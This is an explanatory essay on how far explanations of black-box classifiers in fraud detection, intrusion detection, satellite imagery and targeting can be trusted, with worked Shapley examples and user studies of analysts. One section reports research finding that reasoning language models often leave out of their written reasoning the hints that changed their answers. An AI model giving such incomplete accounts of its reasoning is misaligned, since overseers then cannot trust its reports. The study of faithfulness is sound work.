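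Microsoft explained that the model had flagged the Gmail messages because they resembled messages used in spam attacks. This explains little, because a spam filter flags any message that it rates as similar enough to spam. Microsoft's explanation doesn't identify the resemblance or account for why the model had started to give it so much weight. Microsoft fixed the problem by 1 May by going back to the previous version of the model. Engineers can undo a black box's mistake without understanding it if they have kept a version that worked, although they may lose whatever the new version did better.

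Software errors with a known cause have done at least as much damage. In September 2025, Microsoft's anti-spam engine mishandled web addresses inside other addresses. It blocked safe links in Exchange Online and Teams and quarantined some emails, according to Digitpatrox's *Anti-spam bug blocks links in Exchange Online, Teams*. From 5 February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined more legitimate emails. Microsoft traced that fault to an updated rule for detecting malicious web addresses, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026).

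After Microsoft identified the faulty rule, it still had to release the quarantined messages. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that by 10 February the release process had also developed a fault, which Microsoft had to fix before it could empty the quarantine.

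## Can an explanation added afterwards be trusted?

Microsoft's explanation for its filter's mistakes with Gmail messages was vague. A post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, can be more specific. It might attribute 0.2 of a payment's score to the age of the account, or colour the part of a satellite image that most affected the output. But it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what the model actually relied on. Faithfulness varies a lot between methods and between models. Even a perfectly faithful explanation shows only what the model relied on, which may have little to do with what makes a payment illicit or a building a military target.

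### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution divides a model's score among the features of the input. One common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the flagged payment, such as one with a different amount and another with an older account. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the scores, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original. The weights on the features are the explanation. Because LIME creates the copies at random, a second run can produce different weights for the same payment.

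The main alternative is SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. One version, TreeSHAP, works on models built from decision trees. According to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), TreeSHAP has become almost a default for explaining fraud models made with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many such trees.

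For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Other methods work backwards through the network. A gradient map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, and Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers to highlight broader regions.

Software can also show the past cases that most resemble the flagged one. An investigator might learn that the importer's payment looks like three payments by a car dealer who turned out to be laundering money. This gives her something concrete to compare, but the software that finds the examples may not measure similarity the way the model does.

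A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have removed the flag, such as a lower transaction amount. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by making that change and running it again. But many different changes may remove the same flag, and the software has to select which to show.

### A Shapley value worked out in full

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which can be calculated by hand when there are only two features. Suppose a model uses only whether the payee is new and whether the amount is round. The importer's $40,000 transfer has both features and scores 0.90. A payment with neither feature scores 0.10, one with only a new payee scores 0.40, and one with only a round amount scores 0.20.

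A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the features could arrive. Here there are two orders:

| Order | New payee adds | Round amount adds |
|---|---|---|
| New payee, then round amount | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Round amount, then new payee | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

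The two values add up to 0.80, which is the difference between the importer's score and the starting score of 0.10.

If the payee had been familiar, the score would have fallen by 0.70, from 0.90 to 0.20, and not by 0.50, as a reader could easily assume from the Shapley value. The Shapley value is smaller because the two features together raise the score by 0.40 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method credits each feature with half of this extra amount. With a threshold of 0.8, either a familiar payee or an uneven amount alone would have been enough to remove the flag, so there are also two correct counterfactual explanations.

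This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the importer laundered money. If the importer was paying a new supplier after selling its warehouse, the payee would still be new and the amount still round, so the model would give the same four scores and the Shapley values would still be 0.50 and 0.30.

Real models are harder to explain because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually uses a sample of them, although TreeSHAP can calculate exact values efficiently.

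A model needs a value for every input, so SHAP usually "removes" a feature by replacing its value with values from other cases. In network traffic, this can create records that couldn't exist, such as a connection that doesn't use the TCP protocol but has settings only TCP allows. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can agree on all valid traffic and still get different explanations, because the explanation method also queries them about invalid traffic.

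### Heat maps that survive scrambling

A convincing heat map may highlight a missile launcher just because the launcher has sharp edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the network had learned. A heat map that describes what the network relied on should change drastically as a result.

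The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. They also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients, which compares the image with a blank one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its map after the scrambling, but the pixels marked as raising or lowering the score no longer matched those in the original map.

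In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the networks could only memorise which label went with each image. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had based its answer on the digit's shape.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the scrambling test's outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a network with random weights. Failing on one set of images therefore doesn't rule a method out for others. Passing is also weak evidence, since a map can change when the weights do and still highlight the wrong region.

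Heat-map methods have further problems with satellite images, because most were developed for ordinary photographs. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes a network that was 90% confident that a scene contained farmland. Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised its confidence to 99%. Occlusion would therefore count the covered part as evidence against farmland. It is more likely that the remaining farmland was enough for the network to recognise, and that the black rectangle was unlike anything in its training data. That mismatch with the training data also affected the radar experiments with hidden vehicles.

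Klotz and colleagues also describe a scene with five aircraft in which Grad-CAM marked only one. Grad-CAM averages its measurements over the whole image, so the aircraft with the strongest signal can keep the others from showing up on the map. An analyst who saw that map might wrongly conclude that the network had missed four aircraft. Few researchers in the field check for such errors. A review of about 200 papers on explaining satellite-image models, which Klotz and colleagues cite, found that only 16 measured the quality of their explanations.

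### What attribution provably can't do

The misleading 0.50 in the Shapley example illustrates a more general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions always add up to the difference between the score and a baseline. They proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, a user who relies on these attributions can do no better than guessing at some basic questions, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score, or whether the model responds to small changes in that feature at all.

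For example, suppose two models score payments by amount alone. Both give the importer's $40,000 payment a score of 0.90, and both give an average score of 0.10 to the past payments that SHAP uses for comparison. SHAP must then attribute 0.80 to the amount in both cases, because amount is the only feature. But one model might score a $41,000 payment at 0.95 and the other at 0.30. If none of the past payments was close to $41,000, the difference between those two scores doesn't affect the attributions.

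The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where a feature has the same effect everywhere. It also concerns what a method can guarantee across all the models a user might face, so SHAP can still give useful answers for many of them. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to answer that question. To check whether the amount of a payment matters, for example, a bank can score the same payment at $39,000, $41,000 and $45,000.

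### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they ran into this in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, people either chose between explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

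Running the same method twice is an easy check, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong. *Extending XReason* (2025) applied SHAP and LIME twice to a model trained on CICIDS2017, the intrusion dataset with the faulty labels. SHAP gave identical results and LIME gave different ones every time. The paper also compared both with a formal method, which uses logic to find a minimal set of features that guarantees the model's output. The average correlation with the formal method's rankings was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 is perfect agreement. SHAP was more consistent than LIME but no closer to the formal answer. However, a minimal set and a ranking measure somewhat different things, so the low correlations don't prove that SHAP was wrong.

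LIME can also look more stable than it is. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on 12 combinations of intrusion dataset and model, and in six of them, repeated runs always chose the same top features. When the researchers limited LIME's altered copies to records that obey network rules, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell to 0.575. The correlation in a faithfulness test also changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. The researchers changed how LIME sampled its copies at the same time, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

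How far an explanation can be trusted depends as much on the model as on the explanation method. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, applied SHAP to several models trained on the same 590,540 online card payments and measured how closely its feature rankings agreed across 30 samples. The agreement was 0.99 out of 1 for XGBoost but 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. So a bank that has tested SHAP on its old model can't assume it will work on a new one.

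*rCamInspector* (2025), a system that detects hidden cameras from their network traffic, reported better results, with consistency scores of 0.71 to 0.86 for SHAP and LIME. The features these two methods ranked highest were enough to reproduce the performance of the system's models.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing the features an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the model's output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that for images, the result depends on how large the removed pieces are and what replaces them. A supplier's claim that its explanations are "95% faithful" means little unless the supplier also describes the test.

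*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on artificial payment data with planted laundering rings. The study used an explanation method, GNNExplainer, to estimate which transfers had led a neural network to flag a payment. It then measured how closely those transfers matched the actual ring, using intersection over union, the overlap ratio used to score boxes in image detection. The average overlap was 21.4%, against 10.5% for a simpler method based on the network's internal weights and 1.0% for a random choice of transfers.

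Shahbazi and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but it compares the explanation with what made the payment illicit, rather than with the network's reason for flagging it. If the network had flagged a payment for its currency and ignored the ring, a faithful explanation would not have overlapped with the ring. The 21.4%, which comes from only 35 payments, suggests that the network used the rings to some extent, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the explainer.

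Explanations can also go out of date. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) explained the flags of an anomaly detector on card payments, then retrained the detector on newer payments. The study replaced the five features that each explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. The old explanations still identified features that mattered to the retrained detector, but they were consistently less faithful than new ones. If a customer disputes a flag a year later, the bank will need the version of the model that produced it.

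### Why developers still use attributions

Defenders of attribution methods reply that an explanation can help a developer find faults even if it is imperfect. If SHAP attributes most of a model's success in detecting attacks to a packet field that only reflects how a laboratory set up its machines, the developer can remove the field and see whether accuracy drops sharply. The test takes an afternoon, so she loses little time if the explanation was wrong.

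El-Mahmoud and colleagues found some support for this. They used one version of SHAP to rank the inputs of intrusion detectors, removed the lowest-ranked 85% and retrained the detectors. A combined measure of precision and recall typically fell by only 0.68 percentage points, so the rankings clearly contained information about what the detectors needed. However, two of the four datasets were CICIDS2017 and its successor, which contain shortcuts that may let a detector do well with only a few features.

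They also altered some input features to fool a network and checked whether explanations identified them. Standard LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6% of cases, and the version restricted to valid traffic did so in 15%. Such explanations could help a developer decide where to look, but they would be wrong far too often for an analyst who needs the reason for a single flag and usually can't retrain the model to check it. These tests don't show whether explanations improve people's decisions, which would take experiments with people.

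### Reasons written by language models

A list of attributions is hard to read, so some banks are trying out language models that turn it into prose, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system for loan applications. They told a language model which four factors mattered most in a decision and whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In a case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it.

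This was a single case, and the language model, Microsoft's phi-2, was very small, so a larger one might have copied the directions correctly. But the attributions themselves were questionable. Across applicants, income raised the estimated risk about as often as it lowered it. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features but not on their order. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text after the model has written it. A program can compare each claim with the list of attributions, but it won't catch errors in the list itself.

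A language model that makes the decision can also write out its reasoning, and reasoning models do this at length before they answer. Researchers often test whether the account is complete by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but does not appear in the written reasoning, the account is incomplete. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 and found that reasoning models often did not mention the hints that had influenced them.

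Later work has looked for omissions without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but weren't entirely faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported cases where the written reasoning left out important parts of a decision. In its tests on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, tools for examining the model's internal workings didn't help.

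Some of the evidence is positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others to predict what it will do in similar cases, and found that it generally does. About 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from the smallest models, were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor who read them got the next answer wrong. Explanations that help with prediction on average may still be wrong in the case an investigator is examining. If a bank's language model escalated the importer's payment because of the destination country, but wrote that the money had moved too quickly, the investigator could discover this by changing the country in the file and running the model again.

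A correct answer can also come with a poor reason. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 examples of accounting fraud from company filings. In two tasks, the model often chose the right label by matching phrases such as "fictitious sales", without describing how the scheme worked. In another task, most of the passages were misleading because they left out important facts. The model tended to miss these omissions because it looked for false statements.

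### Models that people can read

If explanations added afterwards are unreliable, one option is to use models that don't need them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the best-known advocate of this approach, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that trying to explain black boxes perpetuates bad practice, and that people should design models that are readable from the start. A simplified explanation has to give a different result from its model on some inputs, because otherwise it could replace the model. A readable model, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted features, doesn't have this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

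*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) compared explanations on credit data by applying the explanation for one decision to other applicants as if it were a rule. Explanations drawn directly from a readable model never contradicted that model, but explanations from LIME did, with false positive rates of 3% to 20% depending on the dataset. The lender keeps its full model secret and gives each applicant only the rule that decided their case, so a readable model doesn't have to be public.

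The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that most people never try to build one, and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. Uddin and Aziz's results on card fraud, however, suggest that the loss of accuracy can be large. They tested their models on 118,108 payments, of which 4,133 were fraudulent, and the table converts the models' precision and recall into numbers of payments.

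| Model | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 1,470 | about 3,910 |
| XGBoost | about 1,630 | about 1,050 |
| Neural network using links between payments | about 2,170 | about 900 |

Logistic regression caught about 10% fewer frauds than XGBoost and flagged almost four times as many honest payments. It was the only model in the comparison that a person could read, and Uddin and Aziz used it as a baseline, so the table doesn't show how well a carefully designed readable model would do. Their data also contained hundreds of anonymous features, and a weight on a feature with no known meaning doesn't explain much. The neural network's lead over XGBoost is also uncertain. On the researchers' main measure, the neural network scored 0.63 and XGBoost 0.47 in this test, but the scores were 0.62 and 0.60 when they repeated the comparison on different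 parts of the data.

A readable model can do better when it targets one known scheme. Shahbazi and colleagues cite GARG-AML, a readable score for detecting smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into many small transfers. It reportedly matched or beat neural networks and decision-tree models without any labelled examples. This result doesn't show that it could replace a general detector, but a bank could run several such scores, each for a different scheme.

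These results are little evidence about satellite images, where readability is harder to achieve. A weight on each of a million pixels would be no use to an analyst, so a readable detector would have to work with parts that people recognise, such as wheels or launch tubes. A neural network would probably have to find those parts first. Network traffic looks more promising, because many of its features, such as the duration of a connection, already mean something to an analyst. A readable model that scored 99% on CICIDS2017 might only have learned the same shortcuts as the black boxes, but someone could notice them by reading the model.

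### What a causal model would add

A readable model trained on past cases still learns only associations, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) points out that SHAP and LIME don't establish causes either. A causal model adds assumptions about what causes what, so it can predict the effect of an action.

Suppose a bank has flagged 10,000 accounts and wants to know whether holding their payments for a day prevents further suspicious transfers. In its records, 33% of the accounts it held made another suspicious transfer within a month, compared with 11% of the others. It looks as if holds make things worse. But staff mostly held the accounts that already had a bad history:

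| | Held: accounts | Held: suspicious again | Not held: accounts | Not held: suspicious again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad history | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Clean history | 200 | 10 (5%) | 8,800 | 880 (10%) |

Within each group, the held accounts did better. If an account's history is the only thing that influenced both the hold and what happened afterwards, the bank can estimate the effect of holding every account. It takes the rate for held accounts in each group and weights it by that group's share of all accounts:

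P(suspicious again | do(hold)) = 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 8.5%

The same calculation without a hold gives 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 15%. Holding every account would therefore cut the rate by almost half, although the raw records suggested the opposite.

The result depends on the assumption about history, which the table can't confirm. Staff may also have acted on police tips that nobody recorded. If those tips concerned the most determined launderers, holds work even better than the calculation suggests. If staff tended to hold accounts whose owners were about to stop anyway, the benefit may not exist. The bank could avoid this assumption by choosing at random which accounts to hold, but it would have to let some suspicious payments through.

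Explaining a single flag takes stronger assumptions. A causal model meant to show whether laundering or a warehouse sale produced the importer's transfer would have to include both possibilities, how common each is, and how often each leads to a fast payment abroad. Someone has to supply those figures, and the model can't account for a cause that nobody thought to include.

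## Do explanations help analysts tell good flags from bad ones?

A bank could accept some errors in SHAP's attributions if the attributions helped investigators catch more launderers and clear more innocent customers. Only experiments with people can show whether they do. Two experiments tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts and led to different conclusions.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

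Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used payments from an online retailer. The retailer's model approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones, so analysts mostly see the uncertain cases in between. In the experiment, the analysts accepted or declined past payments whose true outcomes the researchers knew.

The analysts first saw only the records, such as the shipping address and the card's history. Later they also saw the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (another method for decision trees) ranked highest, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

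The score seemed to make the analysts less accurate. They were right 62% of the time with the records alone and 51% with the score. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. With explanations they were right 57% to 60% of the time, but the difference from the score alone wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

Only 15% of the payments the retailer normally sends for review are fraudulent, but Jesus and colleagues had raised this to 50%. Analysts who have learned from experience that most payments are honest will approve most of them, so they will make many more mistakes when half are fraudulent. Accuracy also gives the same weight to declining an honest $10 order as to approving a $1,000 fraud.

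In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) brought the task closer to the analysts' real work. They kept fraud at 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They mainly measured the share of possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. They assumed that approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, partly because it attracts more fraud. They put the cost of declining an honest payment at 0.8 times its value, because some customers pay another way and most come back.

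They also added two placebos, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

This time the score helped, cutting the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51 and raising accuracy from 77% to 82%. Adding explanations slowed the analysts to between 58 and 67 seconds without improving their decisions. Lost revenue was 8.9% with the score alone, 9.0% with random explanations and 9.7% to 11.6% with real ones, though none of the real explanations differed significantly from the score alone.

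The table shows how often the analysts declined fraudulent and honest payments. The ratio is the first rate divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a decision to decline.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: frauds declined | 2021: honest payments declined | 2021: ratio | 2022: frauds declined | 2022: honest payments declined | 2022: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 36% | 16% | 2.3 | 49% | 19% | 2.6 |
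| Records and score | 25% | 20% | 1.3 | 49% | 12% | 4.1 |
| Score and LIME | 27% | 10% | 2.7 | 39% | 8% | 4.8 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 26% | 13% | 2.0 | 41% | 12% | 3.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 31% | 12% | 2.6 | 38% | 11% | 3.6 |
| Score and random features | not tested | not tested | | 39% | 10% | 3.9 |
| Score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | | 30% | 10% | 3.1 |

In 2022, explanations mostly made the analysts more lenient. They declined fewer fraudulent payments and, in most cases, fewer honest ones. Explanations that showed random features helped them about as much as real explanations did.

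The results of the two experiments differ most on the score. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain from explanations in their earlier experiment wasn't statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant, so the results on explanations are closer than the later paper suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues also made several changes to the design at once, which makes it hard to tell which mattered most.

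With only three analysts, neither experiment can rule out a modest benefit. The analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring the explanations by the end.

### Why trust and speed are poor measures

The analysts felt the explanations helped. In 2022, they said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with a real explanation. In 2021, they rated TreeInterpreter the best of the three methods, although they were least accurate with it. High user ratings, like those reported by the developers of the report-drafting tool for banks, therefore don't show that users make better decisions.

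What matters is whether people accept correct flags and reject wrong ones. Suppose a bank's investigators receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct, and the bank tries two kinds of explanation:

| | Correct flags accepted (of 100) | Wrong flags accepted (of 900) | Share of accepted flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Explanation that persuades | 85 | 360 | 19% |
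| Explanation that informs | 85 | 90 | 49% |

Both explanations would look equally good if the bank counted only the launderers it caught, but the persuasive one would look far better if the bank measured trust by how often investigators agreed with the model. Investigators would accept 445 flags with the persuasive explanation and 175 with the other.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran user studies on three datasets for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations didn't increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

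Earlier studies found that explanations helped, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the two together. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often tends to raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

An experiment can also make explanations look useful when the benefit comes from the model's predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study in which five anaesthetists looked for patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with no model. But the study didn't test the predictions alone, which might have helped just as much.

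An explanation that helps people predict what the model will do may also fail to help them tell good flags from bad ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's success at predicting the model didn't indicate whether explanations would help with a real task. For example, an investigator may learn that the model always flags new payees and still not know which of them are launderers.

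*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

If this pattern holds for satellite images, analysts could benefit even from a detector that is less accurate than they are, as Maven's was. The comparison is less useful for a bank because people can't review 10 million transactions by themselves. The bank has to compare ways of dividing the work between people and the model.

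### Advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people rely on AI in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to ignore its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' reliance also depended on how competent the researchers said the adviser was. A vendor's claim that its model is "highly accurate" may therefore influence analysts before they have seen any flags.

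Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a course. Their results therefore don't show whether a short course on AI could do harm by teaching people just enough to become overconfident.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found that they were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Training may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the cadets all attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

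People can also be too sceptical of machines. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training that only taught people to doubt machines could make this kind of error more common.

A more accurate model can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Staff who use a bank's crime model may instead start to dismiss even the few correct flags, as Axelsson feared would happen with intrusion alarms.

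### What intelligence analysts need from an explanation

Neither the fraud studies nor the aircraft experiments tested intelligence analysts, imagery analysts or money-laundering investigators, and the fraud results may not apply to these groups. A retailer finds out about a missed fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, so its analysts can learn from their mistakes. Money-laundering investigators and imagery analysts often don't find out when they are wrong.

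Chris Baber's team at the University of Birmingham developed a theory of what an explanation should do for intelligence analysts. The work was for CREST, a research centre that the UK's intelligence agencies partly fund. CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* (2021) treats explanation as a process in which two parties agree on which features matter and why. It describes three levels of relevance, which the furniture importer's $40,000 payment can illustrate:

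| Level | What it adds | In the importer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Features that typically occur together | A new account, a new payee and money that leaves within an hour |
| Belief | A reason why they occur together | Launderers move money before the bank can react |
| Policy | What to do about it | Ask for an invoice before releasing the next payment |

SHAP or LIME can list the features, but a person has to supply the belief and the policy. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, make this point about a stock market monitoring screen that shows the features behind each alert. The list may prompt a trader to investigate, but they argue that it can't be an explanation by itself, because the trader can't question the beliefs behind it. They want users to be able to dispute the system's reasoning, for instance by asking what it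 would output if one feature were absent.

The fraud analysts asked for something similar in interviews after the 2022 experiment. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions and whether the underlying information was accurate.

The Birmingham work proposes a framework but doesn't test whether such explanations improve decisions. Including a belief could also make a wrong explanation more persuasive. For example, "Launderers move money before the bank can react" sounds convincing even if the importer was paying a supplier.

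*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, recommends trying tools in real use and asking analysts how well they work. Dstl staff had found controlled experiments with analysts less helpful than they hoped, because few military staff are free to take part and often nobody knows what the right answer was.

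The guidance favours transparent systems because analysts trust a system less if they can't see how it reached its answer, and this slows them down. It warns that AI may cut the time a decision takes from weeks to minutes, but that analysts then lose some of the time saved working out why the AI gave its answer. These points concern trust and speed, but the fraud experiments show that users' confidence can rise without their decisions improving.

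Dstl also distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that someone can check, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years. Its doubts about experiments apply mainly to mysteries. If the agency has since found out whether an object in last year's image was a missile launcher, that question is a puzzle, and the agency could run the fraud experiment with imagery analysts and old images.

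### Changing how analysts work

Analysts could record their own judgement before they see the model's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, and some still relied too much on the AI, so deciding first doesn't eliminate automation bias. It might reduce it, but the experiments can't show this because every participant decided first.

Baber and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a road traffic experiment. Participants chose how to control the traffic joining a highway, gave a reason, and compared their answer with a computer's, which was sometimes wrong. They often failed to notice that the computer had the wrong ramp or had misread a graph.

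Deciding first also takes time. Without the score, the fraud analysts needed 28 seconds longer per payment and passed 5.9% of payments to a senior colleague, compared with 2.2% when they had it. A bank's investigator can't be fully independent anyway, because she knows the model flagged every payment in her queue. The bank could mix in payments the model didn't flag, but she would then spend part of her day on ordinary customers.

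Another remedy is to show analysts the evidence against a flag. The explanations in the fraud experiments did some of this by marking in green the features that lowered the score, but the analysts' decisions didn't improve. Those features only describe the model's calculation, though. Someone would have to look for evidence about the payment itself, such as a contract for the sale of the importer's warehouse. The search for disqualifying information that Palantir added after Minab is closer to looking for that kind of evidence, but the fraud experiments can't show how well it works.

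With some systems, analysts could use the AI's confidence to decide when to accept a recommendation. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* reports a computer model of human decision-making in which the best policy, when no other sources were available, was to accept an AI's recommendation only if its confidence exceeded 94%. Such a rule is no use if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, as with the Air Force's experimental targeting model. As with automatic blocking, the right cut-off also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

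Limiting the number of cases gives analysts more time for each one. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research suggesting that people rely more on automation under time pressure. But extra time helps little if analysts have nothing useful to examine. The fraud analysts spent 6 to 16 seconds longer on each payment when they had explanations than when they had only the score, and their decisions were no better.

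Some teams have too little time for any of these remedies. At 51 seconds per payment, a fraud analyst could review about 560 in an eight-hour day. The busiest security analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey had more than 5,000 alerts a day, which leaves less than six seconds for each. Their employers would have to cut the number of alerts before explanations could help.

People may also blame caseload for errors that managers chose to accept. Early reports on Israel's Lavender system described reviews lasting only seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. They attribute the army's use of the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, giving reviewers more time would have changed little unless commanders had also demanded stronger evidence.

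## How can a model's error rate be measured without looking inside it?

Commanders and bank managers need to know how many errors a model makes before they can sensibly decide how many to accept. A validator, who tests the model and ideally had no part in building it, can find out without understanding how it works. She gives it cases whose answers she knows and counts the mistakes. Her main difficulty is finding suitable cases, and for some kinds of flag there aren't any.

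### Ground truth from outside the model

The validator first needs ground truth that doesn't depend on the model. If she asks investigators whether its flags were right, and they rely on the flags when they answer, she is partly measuring the model against itself.

Banks have several imperfect substitutes for knowing whether an alert was correct. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper from August 2026, mentions three: whether staff escalated the alert, whether the bank reported the customer, and whether it closed the account. It calls none of them a gold standard, and warns that a more drastic outcome isn't necessarily a more accurate label.

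*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) illustrates how much such labels can leave out. It used simulated payments, so its developers knew which ones were criminal, but only 14.5% of the criminal payments received a confirmed label. Those designed to evade detection received one about half as often as standard criminal payments. The test data contained just 44 confirmed cases. If a model found 33 of them, its measured recall would be 75%, but chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 60% to 85%.

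To test a model on satellite images, people often label the same images by eye and compare the model's answers with theirs. *A Deep Learning Pipeline for Solid Waste Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2025) checked its test labels by eye. This works if a person can reliably see what is there, but if a decoy launcher fools both the person and the model, the test will record a correct detection. Images of an army's own training grounds are more reliable for testing, because someone there knows what was parked where.

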